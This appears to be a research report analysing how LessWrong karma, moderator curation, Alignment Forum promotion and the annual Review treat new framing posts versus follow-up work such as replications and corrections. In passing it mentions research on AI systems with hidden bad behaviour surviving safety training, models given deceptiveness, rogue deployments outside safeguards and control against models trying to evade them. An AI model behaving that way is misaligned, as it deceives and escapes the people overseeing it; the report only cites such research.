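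In LessWrong's figures from Inkhaven, posts by the residents averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's. Residents wrote 11 of the month's top 20 posts. Those 11 were about 5% of the residents' posts, while the other nine were under 2% of everyone else's.

The residents' success fits Byrnes's complaint that quick posts do well, since few people could complete a replication every day for a month. It doesn't show that speed was the reason, because the residents were writers who had paid to attend, some may already have had a following, and they may have upvoted each other's work. LessWrong's team took the higher average as evidence of quality.

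Follow-up work can also score well, at least when the original is famous. The *AI 2027* team posted an update to its forecasting model on 31 December 2025. The post reached 147 points, over four times the average for all posts in November.

Brooks and two colleagues came closer to measuring the content of posts, using the Effective Altruism Forum. One of them, Alejandro Botas, had a language model grade every fourth post since the start of 2024 from 1 to 10, giving it a set of criteria and relevant material from earlier posts. The criteria covered several aspects of quality, including reasoning and evidence, as well as the author's fame, how attention-grabbing the title was and how likely the ideas were to spread. They did not include novelty, but the same method could be used to sort new framings from follow-up work.

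Botas checked the grades by comparing them with karma. More capable models gave grades that agreed more closely with karma, which he took as a sign that the grades measured real quality. He acknowledged that karma is a flawed standard and that having philosophers grade the same posts would be better.

Checking the model's labels against karma would be circular in a study of bias in karma. If voters undervalue replications, a model adjusted to agree with voters will also rate them too low, and the results won't show the bias. People who haven't seen the karma scores would have to check the labels instead.

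### How to test the claim directly

A researcher would first need a sample of alignment posts. AI Safety Info, a project that explains AI safety to the public, maintains a dataset of alignment writing that grew out of a 2022 analysis of the field. For that analysis, researchers also trained a classifier that could recognise relevant articles outside their original collection. The dataset and classifier would help to find posts, but controlling for topic would take more work, because LessWrong's "AI" tag covers the whole field and the site's team said in 2023 that most narrower tags were missing from many older posts.

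At least two people should then label each post as a framing, an extension, a test, a correction or a mix. They should see the text without the author's name, karma or comments, because knowing that a post did well could make it seem more original. They will still recognise some famous posts, so the researcher should check whether the results change when those posts are left out.

Recording whether a correction targets an idea or a person would also help. On the Effective Altruism Forum, many of the posts that most divided voters up to 2021 seemed to criticise organisations, norms or individuals. But several of the best-received posts also criticised ideas or institutions, so criticism alone doesn't prevent a post from being well received.

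A common measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each label 40% of posts as framings, 40% as extensions, 10% as tests and 10% as corrections, they will agree on 34% of posts by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.70. If κ were near zero, the distinction between these categories would be too vague to support any claim about karma.

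The researcher also has to choose what to count. Votes per view allow for differences in readership, but the people who open a technical follow-up are probably more interested in it than the average reader would be. The earlier example of a framing post with 2,000 readers and a follow-up with 600 would look like this if the front page had shown each title to 20,000 people:

| | Framing post | Follow-up post |
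|---|---|---|
| People who open it | 2,000 | 600 |
| Share of them who upvote it | 4% | 10% |
| Upvotes | 80 | 60 |
| Upvotes per 1,000 people shown the title | 4 | 3 |

The follow-up gets more votes per view, but the framing post still gets more upvotes from the same number of people shown the title, because more of them click on it. A study should report both the click rate, which measures how well a post attracts readers, and votes per view, which measures how well it satisfies them.

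For the second stage, a simple model would be:

log-odds of an upvote = author + month + topic + effect of length + effect of kind

The author term gives each writer their own baseline, so the estimated effect of a post's kind comes from comparing framings and follow-ups by the same person. An effect of −0.69 for tests would mean that they had half the odds of an upvote that framing posts had. The researcher could use the same model terms to study how many people open a post, but if new vocabulary attracts readers because it makes good titles, controlling for the title would remove part of the effect the critics describe.

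Outsiders can get some of the necessary data, but not all of it:

| Data | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Text, author, date and tags | Public |
| LessWrong karma, Alignment Forum karma and number of votes | Public |
| Number of people who opened a post | LessWrong's team |
| Who saw the title, and in what position | LessWrong's team |
| Which user cast each vote | LessWrong's team |
| Whether a post is a framing or a follow-up | Nobody yet |

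The Effective Altruism Forum's public interface has a field for view counts, but a user reported that requesting them always returned an empty result. In the same discussion, someone with access to the counts opposed publishing them because they expected authors to chase views, which they considered a poor sign of quality. LessWrong's team could avoid that problem by giving researchers the counts privately or running the analysis itself.

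A cruder test is possible without the team's help. If follow-ups average half as much karma as framings, comparing about 50 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming karma varies as much as it does in Gwern's sample of LessWrong posts. Controlling for author and topic would require more posts. Karma alone also couldn't show whether readers preferred one kind of post or were just shown it more often.

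Comparing posts' LessWrong karma with their Alignment Forum karma could help show whose votes are responsible for any karma advantage for framings, but no known study has done this. If the ratio of LessWrong to Alignment Forum karma is higher for framings than for follow-ups by the same authors, general readers probably favour framings more than alignment researchers do. If the ratio is the same, the two groups may share a preference or have none.

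A researcher would have to follow authors over time to find out whether karma changes what they write. The researcher could look at authors who have published both new framings and follow-ups, and see what they write after a follow-up scores much better or worse than their usual work. Randomly boosting the exposure of some follow-ups would give stronger evidence, because a low score might otherwise reflect a weak post on work its author had already decided to drop.

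## What moderators choose to curate

LessWrong's moderators say they curate posts that seem especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important. If they curated three a week, they would pick roughly one post in 40 at the early 2026 rate of posting.

The stated standard doesn't exclude follow-up work, since a replication can be instructive and a correction can be important. "Insightful" might favour new ideas, though people can also have insights about old ones. Moderators almost never curate organisations' announcements or news that won't matter in a few years. This could count against tests of one AI model, whose results may go out of date sooner than a general concept.

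Roughly 15,000 people open the curation email. If 1% of them gave the curated post a one-point upvote, it would gain 150 points, more than five times the November 2025 average karma for posts from outside the Inkhaven residency. Nobody has published the percentage who actually upvote. A study that compares framings with follow-ups should use each post's karma from just before curation, because later scores partly reflect the moderators' choice.

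A podcast called LessWrong (Curated & Popular) narrates every curated post and every post with at least 125 karma. One episode is Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a clear example of a framing post that moderators curated. Dai separates problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand, and are therefore unlikely to ignore, from obscure ones they may overlook when deciding whether to deploy an AI. One commenter called this "a really useful framing" and mentioned a related post already in progress.

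### The reasons moderators give

When moderators curate a post, one of them usually explains the choice in a comment. The table sorts 20 of these comments, all on alignment or closely related subjects, by the main reason given. Raemon wrote 15, most of which appear in *All of Raemon's Comments + Replies*, and Ruby wrote five.

| Main reason for curating the post | Notices |
|---|---|
| A new concept, question or approach | 5 |
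| A clear explanation of existing ideas or work | 4 |
| An important point or question, with no more specific reason | 4 |
| An empirical result | 3 |
| A synthesis of evidence, arguments or open problems | 3 |
| Criticism, correction or a worked disagreement | 1 |

The sample is small and not random, and it contains nothing from 2026. Even if it were random, 5 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 11% to 47%. Some notices gave several reasons, and sorting the doubtful ones differently could put between three and seven in the first row.

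The clearest example of a new concept is in a post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about "rogue deployments", which are roughly AI systems running outside their developer's safeguards. The moderator Raemon curated the post and called the concept "a helpful way of carving up the AI safety space". He also curated a proposal for a new approach, studying "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a problem such as deceptiveness. He doubted that the early experiments would reveal much about real systems, but he chose the proposal partly because it would make alignment easier to test and study scientifically.

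Ruby had a similar reason for curating a post that asked how people should change their minds in response to future evidence. He praised its novelty, saying he rarely saw anyone ask this. He also pointed out that negative results need interpretation, and compared the post to preregistration, in which scientists publish their plans or predictions before they have the data.

Moderators chose the empirical posts for varied reasons, and being incremental evidently didn't rule a post out. Raemon described one curated interpretability paper as a healthy "incremental advance", although he wasn't sure such work would ever solve the main problems of aligning a superintelligence. The details he mentioned suggest this was the Anthropic paper that Neel Nanda later tried to reproduce.

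None of the 20 notices mentions a replication, but this is weak evidence of bias. If 5% of alignment posts were replications and moderators ignored whether a post was one when choosing, a sample of 20 would still contain none about 36% of the time.

### Explanations of old ideas

Ruby's curation notices are the clearest evidence that moderators don't simply favor novelty. One post he curated explained Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, which people often take to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Ruby wrote that simple explanations of notable concepts were "among my favorite genre of posts". The post was also a correction, since he worried that people were citing the theorem for the claim in its title without checking whether the proof supported it.

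Ruby also curated a collection of wiki pages on alignment from 2015–2017. They covered ideas that regular readers would already know, such as the orthogonality thesis (an AI could combine high intelligence with almost any goal) and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it). Ruby said the pages had made even these familiar ideas clearer to him.

He applied the same taste to other subjects. In 2025 he curated an explainer on flaws in futarchy, a proposal to make decisions using prediction markets. He had first encountered the idea in 2012 and was glad to see someone examine it critically. He also curated a post arguing that most people are wrong about when to buy insurance, and one criticising Bayesianism, the theory of belief that much of LessWrong takes for granted. He did mention novelty for the last post, which made a claim he didn't recall seeing before.

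Raemon likewise curated a post about research bottlenecks because it explained them more clearly than anything he had read. But he wrote that after a wave of "distillations" (posts that summarise other people's work), he tended to flinch at the word in a title, because many were mediocre and good ones took great skill.

Raemon also told one author that a post would be easier to remember and link to if its title named its main insight, and suggested "Serial vs Parallel Research Time". Moderators who like memorable labels may be drawn to framing posts, which come with one. But an author can easily give a follow-up a descriptive title, so follow-ups needn't be at a lasting disadvantage.

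### How curation treats criticism

Only one notice in the table gave criticism or disagreement as the main reason. In it, Raemon praised Holden Karnofsky for exploring his disagreements with Nate Soares of MIRI in detail and for trying to state Soares's view in terms Soares would accept.

The count of one depends heavily on how the notices are sorted. The post on the good regulator theorem corrected a common misreading. Another post contrasted myths about AI safety with reality, and Raemon curated it because he thought its overall point was true and important. In 2025, he gave a similar reason for curating a LessWrong post in which Nanda used himself as an example of why people should be careful about whose strategic judgement they trust. Counting these three posts would raise the total from 1 to 4 out of 20.

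Moderators also use the notices to direct readers to criticism. When Ruby curated an overview of the research agenda of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, he linked to a comment by Dmitry Vaintrob. Jacob Hilton, who wrote the overview, had called the comment the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began that line of work. Raemon praised an experiment as one of the more interesting alignment results in a while, then recommended a comment whose author questioned what the experiment had measured and made predictions that could settle the question.

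Similarly, he liked that *AI 2027* rested on a lot of research and was concrete enough to disagree with, but he also said that a third scenario would have helped and linked to two posts that argued the opposite case. In another notice, he said he had curated a post on open problems in decision theory partly for the discussion in its comments.

A correction can therefore gain readers when moderators curate the post it criticises. However, the critic doesn't get a star or a separate email, and the karma from the extra readers goes mainly to the original post. This may be enough for readers who want to know what is wrong with an idea, but it's a smaller reward for the critic.

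Moderators may curate a post without agreeing with it. Ruby compared the site's promotion of content to an upvote rather than a vote of agreement. He was discussing a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that LessWrong had advertised by changing the site's appearance. By his estimate, 80–95% of the reason for advertising it was the team's usual promotion of good writing, and the rest was agreement with its message. He added that Yudkowsky's work was reliably good and had shaped the site, and that the team would probably do the same for another major contributor, such as Scott Alexander.

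If a similar attitude affects curation, well-known authors have an advantage whether they write framings or follow-ups. Moderators are also sometimes connected to the work they curate. Raemon disclosed that Lightcone, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, had done much of the work on the *AI 2027* website, and Ruby curated a post by Raemon on improving one's reasoning.

### What moderators can judge

Follow-up posts may reach fewer readers because they require more background knowledge, which moderators can also lack. Ruby said he had not read all of ARC's research and wasn't especially qualified to comment on it, but he curated the overview partly because it explained the work to outsiders. He would have found a technical correction to one of ARC's results harder to assess.

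Length can also put moderators off. Ruby was reluctant to curate one long post on clear thinking because he kept losing interest in it, but he curated it after Raemon told him the length was justified. This suggests that a demanding post can still be curated, but needs at least one moderator to vouch for it. Such a moderator is easier to find for a general essay than for a replication of a specialised experiment.

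Moderators may struggle to tell whether an idea is new. In a dispute about whether a post had overlooked an earlier paper, Raemon said he couldn't judge whether the post had left out anything obvious. He suggested treating a LessWrong post as a journal submission and the comments as peer review. Another user replied that readers should worry about the site's standards, because only one person had raised the problem and the community hadn't rewarded him for it. LessWrong's readers also start voting as soon as a post appears, whereas a journal editor can hold back a paper until its author answers the referees.

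### The posts that moderators passed over

To find out whether moderators prefer framings, a researcher would need to know how many posts of each kind they could have chosen:

relative curation rate = (curated framings / all framings) / (curated follow-ups / all follow-ups)

Suppose authors publish 100 framings and 20 follow-ups, and moderators curate five framings and one follow-up. Curated framings outnumber curated follow-ups by five to one, but the relative rate is 1 because moderators curated 5% of each. If authors had published 100 follow-ups and moderators had still curated only one, the relative rate would be 5.

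Even if moderators curated framings at a much higher rate than follow-ups, that wouldn't prove they prefer framings, because they may tend to consider posts that already have a lot of karma. If 30% of framings and 10% of follow-ups had enough karma to be considered, and moderators curated a tenth of the considered posts in each group, they would curate 3% of all framings and 1% of all follow-ups. The difference would come entirely from the earlier votes.

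Researchers could use public data to compare how often moderators curate new framings and follow-up work, if they first classified the posts. But moderators curate so few posts that distinguishing a curation rate of 2.4% from one of 4.8% with 80% power would take about 940 posts of each kind. Only the moderators could supply a list of posts they seriously considered and rejected. Curation notices can't replace that list, because moderators write them to explain what they liked about the posts they curated. Ruby once made an exception to his rule against putting newsletters on the front page because the issue was the first in a new series. A similar preference for first instalments could affect curation without appearing in a notice.

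### Promotion to the Alignment Forum

Members of the Alignment Forum can post there directly, but everyone else has to post on LessWrong and wait for someone to move the post across. In an early discussion of the process, a moderator listed eight people who could move posts and said that one of them had the final say. Any member could suggest a post. Comments were easier to move, because any member could promote one, and a member's reply from the Alignment Forum promoted the comment automatically.

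The moderator was answering a contributor who found the choices haphazard. Only one of the contributor's posts, a comparison of decision theories, had moved across. The contributor thought three other posts were more relevant because they "make new claims" or encourage other people to make them. So at least one writer expected novelty to count in a post's favour, though no moderator in the discussion said it did.

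The contributor also wondered whether every moderator had read the missing posts and rejected them. The moderator thought it more likely that nobody had considered them. One of the eight people on the list said they promoted posts "pretty haphazardly" and weren't sure they had ever promoted one they hadn't known about before it was published. This process would favour authors with the right contacts, but it wouldn't obviously favour new framings over follow-up work.

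In a later discussion, a researcher complained that the Alignment Forum's membership form looked like an application but never got a reply. They asked for acceptance rates or examples of successful candidates, and said it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get a post onto the forum. They also worried that the forum could look like an old boys' club because membership depended so much on trust.

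A moderator replied that being a member was more like being a journal's editor than one of its authors, so members needed a long record of alignment work that the moderators thought was good. Authors who only wanted a post promoted could ask after a day and would get a yes or no within 24 hours. The moderator received only one or two such requests a month and could have handled ten times as many, but explaining every decision would have taken two or three full-time staff.

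The moderator also told the researcher that their record fell short of the bar, but conceded that the team might have a "blindspot" about transparency research, which tries to make AI systems understandable. That work was easier to publish in computer science journals than more theoretical alignment research, so the moderators missed much of it. They could easily have overlooked experimental follow-ups for the same reason, even if they had nothing against them.

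Both discussions are several years old, and practice may have changed since. Promotion still affects which posts can be compared on both karma scores, because a post that stays on LessWrong has no Alignment Forum karma. If moderators promote only outstanding follow-ups, a comparison limited to promoted posts would make alignment researchers seem to like follow-up work more than they do.

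## What readers value and link to after a year

Karma and curation mostly reflect how people react to a post in its first days or weeks. In the annual Review, LessWrong users vote on which posts from one to two years earlier were most valuable. If readers upvoted framing posts mainly because the ideas were new, those posts should do worse in the Review than follow-up posts with the same karma.

LessWrong's team had a similar worry when it started the Review. When launching the first one in 2019, Raemon wrote that readers upvote some posts because everyone agrees they are true and important, and others because they are more like "exciting hypotheses". Another team member wanted to counteract the internet's focus on whatever is currently popular, which makes it hard for people to build on each other's ideas. LessWrong now compares the Review to peer review, held after the hype has faded and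 flaws have had time to surface.

### How the Review works

The Review usually runs through December and January. For two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and posts with at least two positive votes advance to the review stage. Over the next month, anyone can write a review, which is a comment evaluating the post. Posts with at least one review then enter a two-week final vote. According to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, users could vote if they had opened their account before the start of 2023, the year under review.

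Each voter has 500 points, and a vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 of them. A vote of 1 ("good") uses 1 point, a vote of 4 ("important") uses 10 and a vote of 9 ("extremely important") uses 45. A voter can therefore cast either 50 votes of 4 or 11 votes of 9. With ordinary karma, a reader can strongly upvote every post they enjoy.

Most posts published in 2022 received no preliminary votes in that year's Review. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that 579 of the 5,330 posts received preliminary votes, 363 qualified for the review phase and 168 reached the final vote. The table compares that Review with the next two, using figures from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

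| Posts from | Published | Nominated by at least one user | Reviewed, with a positive final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 161 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 |

The latest Review results, published in February 2026, cover posts from 2024. The Review of 2025 posts should open in December 2026 if the team keeps to its usual schedule.

A post's original karma still affects its chances in the review, because people can only nominate and review posts they remember. Of the 50 posts from 2024 with the most karma, 38 had at least one review, compared with about 3% of the year's other posts. Most of the 12 exceptions were announcements, news or calls to action, but they also included *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known experiment in which AI models' hidden bad behaviour survived safety training. A follow-up that few people saw when it came out will probably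 never reach the final vote.

Users with a lot of karma also have more influence on the result. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 333 people cast 5,007 votes, and the 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma cast 56% of them. In the two Reviews since then, the team has also multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so the same vote counts twice as much from someone with 1,000 karma as from someone with 100. If framing posts earn their authors more karma, those authors also have more influence on the Review.

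### Karma and Review votes

Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review. Ben Pace reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of the 430 eligible users took part and evaluated 75 posts. One reader used the team's spreadsheet to calculate a correlation of 0.355 between the posts' karma and their Review votes.

The figure rises to 0.425 without *Affordance Widths*, which ended on about −140. A team member thought people had voted it down because they didn't want its author in a book of the year's best posts. Raemon (2024) recalled in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* that the voting page had hidden authors' names that year, but voters evidently recognised this author. The team later stopped hiding names.

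Squaring these correlations shows that karma accounted for 13% of the variation in Review votes, or 18% without the outlier. With only 75 posts, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is wide, from about 0.14 to 0.54.

In a graph of karma against Review votes, the two rose together up to about 150 karma, but the relationship was unclear above that. A commenter took this as weak evidence that high karma attracts more karma, so the extra no longer reflects what readers will later think of a post. The experiments with random votes and download counts make this explanation plausible.

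Another user pointed out that everyone had to vote at full strength until June 2018, which may have inflated the scores of very popular posts. Someone else thought the relationship held all the way up except for three extreme posts at the top of the Review.

The selection of posts also weakens the correlation, because a post needed two nominations to be in the sample, and this excluded most of the year's low-karma posts. If the correlation for all posts were 0.7, and karma varied half as much among the nominated posts as among all posts, the correlation among nominated posts would be only about 0.44 under standard assumptions. The posts above 150 karma are fewer and cover a smaller part of the range, so the correlation among them could be hard to see even if high karma never attracted more karma.

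The correlation between karma and Review votes may overstate how far the two agree about quality, because people read high-karma posts more often and mostly vote in the Review on posts they have read.

The two groups of voters also differed, since anyone with an account can give karma. When the team recounted the 2018 votes to include only Alignment Forum users, *Are minimal circuits daemon-free?* moved into the overall top ten. That post examines a technical question about an earlier idea, that a system trained for one purpose might contain a "daemon" that pursues another. Its rise fits the argument that work requiring prior reading does better when specialists vote. In the second Review, though, the team found no major differences between high-karma users and all voters at the top of the rankings.

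Readers were also judging different things, since an upvote means "I want to see more of this" and a Review vote is about how important a contribution the post made. A reader could enjoy an essay enough to upvote it and still give it no votes in the Review a year later.

No correlation figure seems to have been published for any year after 2018. In *2019 Review Voting Results*, the team reported "little correlation" between karma and votes in either of the first two Reviews. It found this reassuring, because a Review that reproduced the karma ranking wouldn't be worth the effort. But the 2018 correlations were 0.355 and 0.425, so "little" may mean a moderate correlation in 2019 as well.

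A correlation can't show which kind of post gained from the second vote. For that, a researcher could label the posts in a Review and fit a simple model:

Review votes = a + b × karma + c × F

Here F is 1 for follow-up posts and 0 for framing posts. If c is positive, follow-ups do better in the Review than framing posts with the same karma, as the critics would expect. If c is zero, the Review repeats whatever preference the karma scores already contain. The votes and scores are public, so the only missing data are the labels marking each post as follow-up or framing.

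### Framings and follow-ups among the leading posts

Nobody seems to have published such labels, so the table below uses labels made for this report. They cover the 15 highest-ranked posts about AI alignment or AI risk in two Reviews, as listed in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. A single coder assigned the labels knowing the posts' ranks and authors, so they are much weaker evidence than the blind coding that a proper study would need.

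| Kind of post | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | *Death With Dignity*; *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy*; *Simulators*; *Safetywashing*; *Optimality is the tiger* | *AI Control*; *Model Organisms of Misalignment*; *Deep Deceptiveness* |
| Follow-up | *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*; *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*; *On how various plans miss the hard bits*; *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*; *chinchilla's wild implications* | *What a compute-centric framework says*; *Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques*; *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*; *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*; *Scheming AIs* |
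| Mixed | *Reward is not the optimization target* | *Natural Latents: The Math* |
| Neither | *AGI Ruin*; *Let's think about slowing down AI*; *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*; *Without specific countermeasures* | *Statement on AI Extinction*; *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*; *AI Timelines*; *Steering GPT-2-XL*; *SolidGoldMagikarp*; *Davidad's Bold Plan* |

Follow-ups outnumber framings ten to eight. Counting the two mixed posts as framings makes it a tie, and counting them as follow-ups makes it twelve to eight. Several labels are debatable. For example, *Death With Dignity* could be classed as a strategy post, and *Davidad's Bold Plan* explains someone else's proposal in depth, which some people would call follow-up work.

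So framing posts don't dominate the top of either Review. This doesn't show that Review voters favored framings less than karma voters did, because the posts with the most karma in those years might contain the same mix.

Almost all of the ten follow-ups argue about a well-known idea or plan, and none is a replication. Work that tests a specific result appears further down the ranking. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, which re-examined why a published method for finding a model's beliefs works, came 64th in the 2023 Review. Anthropic's paper on dictionary learning came 74th, while Neel Nanda's attempt to replicate it isn't ranked. Matthew Barnett's short correction, *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, came 113th.

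A few posts can be compared before and after the month of reviews, because *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) published the ranking from the preliminary votes. *Simulators* fell from third in that ranking to 15th in the final vote, while *Reward is not the optimization target* stayed fifth. People may have thought less of *Simulators* after reading the reviews, but the final vote also had different voters and a longer ballot.

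Some of the Review's criteria may help framing posts. The team tells reviewers that it is useful to report how many people they have sent a post to, or how it changed their plans. Reviewers can easily tell stories like that about a memorable concept. In the 2024 Review, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took first place and wrote six of the top 50 posts. One reviewer expected to keep thinking for a long time in terms of the colours Carlsmith uses to label attitudes to the world. Another reread the essay on "green" and still wasn't sure that the concept was coherent.

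Follow-up work can also become outdated faster. A reviewer called one 2024 post a neat progress update but "largely obsoleted by more recent posts". When a framing inspires later research, the original post gets some of the credit. *AI Control*, which proposed safeguards that work even if a model is trying to get around them, won the 2023 Review. One of its authors wrote in a review that it was important partly because it had led other people to research the subject.

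Winning the annual review brings a post more readers. The LessWrong team features the top 50 posts of each year on a separate page and has added art to the posts. In a comment on *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, one user worried that the new designs might encourage "insight porn". A moderator had earlier made that complaint about many rationality posts.

### The shortage of critical reviews

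Reviewing a post is a kind of follow-up, because the reviewer checks whether the post holds up. Some authors use reviews to correct themselves. In the 2024 Review, one author admitted that their post about evolution and AI was badly written and deserved its criticism, then tried to restate the argument.

The team has often had trouble getting enough reviews. About a month into the first review phase, 32 people had written 82 reviews, 24 of them of their own posts. Users with more than 1,000 karma had published 95 new posts in roughly the same period. One user found this disappointing, since a review takes less effort than a post and the team was offering $2,000 in prizes.

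A member of the team was pleased that 20–25% of the active users who were eligible to vote did so. He said he wrote posts about ideas that excited him, but had never got into the habit of being excited about reviews. If many authors feel the same way, LessWrong would get more new ideas than reviews even if both earned the same karma.

Raemon published *Please Critique Things for the Review!* in January 2020, and five years later the team was still asking for reviews of all kinds. *Last week of the Discussion Phase* suggested that users review three posts they remembered and argue for posts that deserved a higher place. Such requests sometimes work. In the 2024 Review, one person reviewed a post about AI regulation because Raemon had asked for reviews, "especially critical ones", and recommended against including the post.

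The team also pays for reviews. By late January 2023 it had awarded $4,425 for reviews of 2021 posts, according to *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, and was offering $500 or more for in-depth reviews of leading posts. A year later it awarded $2,900 in prizes to 31 of the 227 reviews of 2022 posts, and had separately paid two users to write reviews. Evidently the team didn't expect karma alone to produce enough reviews.

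A few reviews are long enough to be posts with their own karma. In January 2021, Alex Turner published two such reviews of posts about AI risk (40 and 57 points), and Daniel Kokotajlo published one (85 points). The announcement of that Review's results has 99 points. Three posts are too few to generalize from, but they are among the few scored items that are clearly follow-up work.

The rules discourage criticism in another way. In the discussion under *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the 2024 Review, one user pointed out that a post needs a review to reach the final vote, and that a hostile review counts. A critic who writes a post's first review can therefore help it reach the vote. Critics could wait for someone else to write a favourable review, but that is inconvenient. The user suggested letting people mark reviews as critical, so that they wouldn't qualify a post for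 the vote. Someone replied that each new review also returns the post to the front page, where people who like it may notice it and vote.

Critics also get attention, because the site shows any critical review with at least 10 karma wherever it promotes the winning post. For example, John Wentworth's objections to *AI Control* appear on the page of the best posts, so readers who skim it see the disagreement too.

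Another user wanted an "anti-review" to find popular posts that turned out to be false or badly confused, arguing that a process for picking the best posts doesn't try to falsify anything. Someone replied that anyone could find the failures by comparing karma with the Review results. That works for posts that voters considered and rejected, but many popular posts have no Review score because nobody reviewed them. Negative votes are also hard to interpret, because some people give −1 to many posts as an easy way to make their positive votes count for more.

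The announcement argued that a simple experiment can't answer most of LessWrong's questions, and that even replicable machine-learning results may provide little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Voters who agree might give a careful replication a low score for importance even if they think it was done well.

### Links from later posts

Links are another way to measure a post's lasting influence. LessWrong automatically counts pingbacks, which are links to a post from later posts on the site. In December 2023, Raemon published the totals in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*. The table shows the totals for three posts and their final places in the 2022 Review.

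| Post | Pingbacks | Pingbacks per month since publication | Place in the Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | 158 | 8.6 | 1 |
| *Simulators* | 127 | 8.2 | 15 |
| *Reward is not the optimization target* | 62 | 3.7 | 5 |

*Simulators* had about twice as many links as *Reward is not the optimization target* but finished ten places lower in the vote. Other writers evidently found its vocabulary useful, or at least worth mentioning, even though voters considered it a less important contribution. We would expect this if new framings are easier to refer to than corrections, but one pair of posts can't establish a pattern.

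Posts link to earlier work for different reasons. Jan Kulveit's *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* extends the simulator idea by connecting it to a theory from neuroscience. Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* disputes much of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and accepts other parts. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports how far a group of researchers agreed with each item on the list. *Survival without dignity*, a comic story from 2024, only plays on the title of *Death With Dignity*, but a link from a joke like that would count as much as a link from a detailed rebuttal.

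Pingbacks also favour originals over follow-up work. Suppose ten people each write a test of a framing post and link to that post but not to the other tests. The framing post gains ten pingbacks and the tests gain none, even if readers learn more from the tests. A high count therefore suggests that people kept discussing an idea, which is evidence against the view that framings are soon forgotten, but it doesn't show that the idea held up. To check this for *Simulators*, someone would have to read a random sample of the 127 posts that link to it and record how many extend, test or dispute it.

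### Two checks on the Effective Altruism Forum

On the Effective Altruism Forum, two users have compared karma with more considered judgements. *Karma Police* used the forum's Decade Review, in which people rated posts from −9 to 9 by how valuable they had been. It compared the rankings of the Review's top 150 posts with their places in a karma ranking adjusted for inflation. The correlation was 0.47, which the author considered a passing grade.

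This figure depends on the rough assumption that every post outside the top 371 by karma ranked 1,000th. The author had collected only those 371, and over half of the 150 posts weren't among them, so the correlation largely measures whether a post made the karma list at all. The sample also leaves out high-karma posts that did badly in the Decade Review, which matter most for testing whether karma overrates posts.

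Like the forum's team, the author suspected that karma favours broad posts, in this case over specific criticisms that are valuable but hard to verify. The author's example of a valuable criticism was Nuño Sempere's evaluation of about $200 million in criminal justice spending by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The author guessed that Open Philanthropy might have spent $1–30 million less on that cause if Sempere had had a reason to write the evaluation two years earlier. The author didn't claim that karma had ranked this post badly.

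The second check used Sempere's own estimates of the value of posts that had won a prize on the forum. Another user compared these estimates with karma for eight posts and found a correlation of 0.4. With so few posts, the confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive. The posts also cover a narrower range of quality than the forum as a whole, because all eight had won a prize.

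| Posts | Later judgement | Number of posts | Correlation with karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2018 | Votes in the Review | 75 | 0.36 |
| Effective Altruism Forum, Decade Review | Rank in the Review | 150 | 0.47 |
| Effective Altruism Forum, prize winners | One person's estimate of value | 8 | 0.40 |

The three figures look alike partly by coincidence, since their methods and samples are so different. None of them compares new ideas with work on old ones.

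One respondent to the second check suspected that karma works against novelty. They thought that a new idea takes more effort to understand, so many readers decide the post isn't for them. They added that when a post has hundreds of points, the author is often well known or has written a variation on a favourite theme. LessWrong's critics believe that karma on their own forum favours novelty, and these correlations are compatible with either view.

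The Effective Altruism Forum has since run a simpler poll. For *Your most valuable posts of 2025*, its team asked readers which of the posts they had upvoted seemed most valuable in retrospect. Judging by their titles, the ten winners were mostly broad essays, such as *Politics is an EA blindspot* and *Stop calling them labs*. Because readers could choose only from posts they had upvoted, the poll could not identify good work they had missed or passed over the first time.

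## Framing posts beside the posts that tested or corrected them

Several well-known LessWrong posts drew replies that are easy to identify, so readers can compare their scores. LessWrong's lists of posts show karma and comment counts, but not Alignment Forum karma or whether moderators curated a post. Old posts keep gaining votes, so each score below needs a date.

### Replies to *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, his case for expecting catastrophe, on 5 June 2022. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, answered two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps soon and without a clear warning. He disputed many other points, including Yudkowsky's claim that researchers could learn little from weaker systems before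 building dangerous ones.

In LessWrong's list for June 2022, as of August 2025, *AGI Ruin* had 940 points and 708 comments, and Christiano's reply had 900 points and 223 comments. The next-highest post from that month had 442 points. The two posts also ranked first and second in LessWrong's list for all of 2022, as of April 2025. *AGI Ruin* is more a collection of arguments than a new concept, but the pair at least shows that a reply can score nearly as well as the most popular post of its year.

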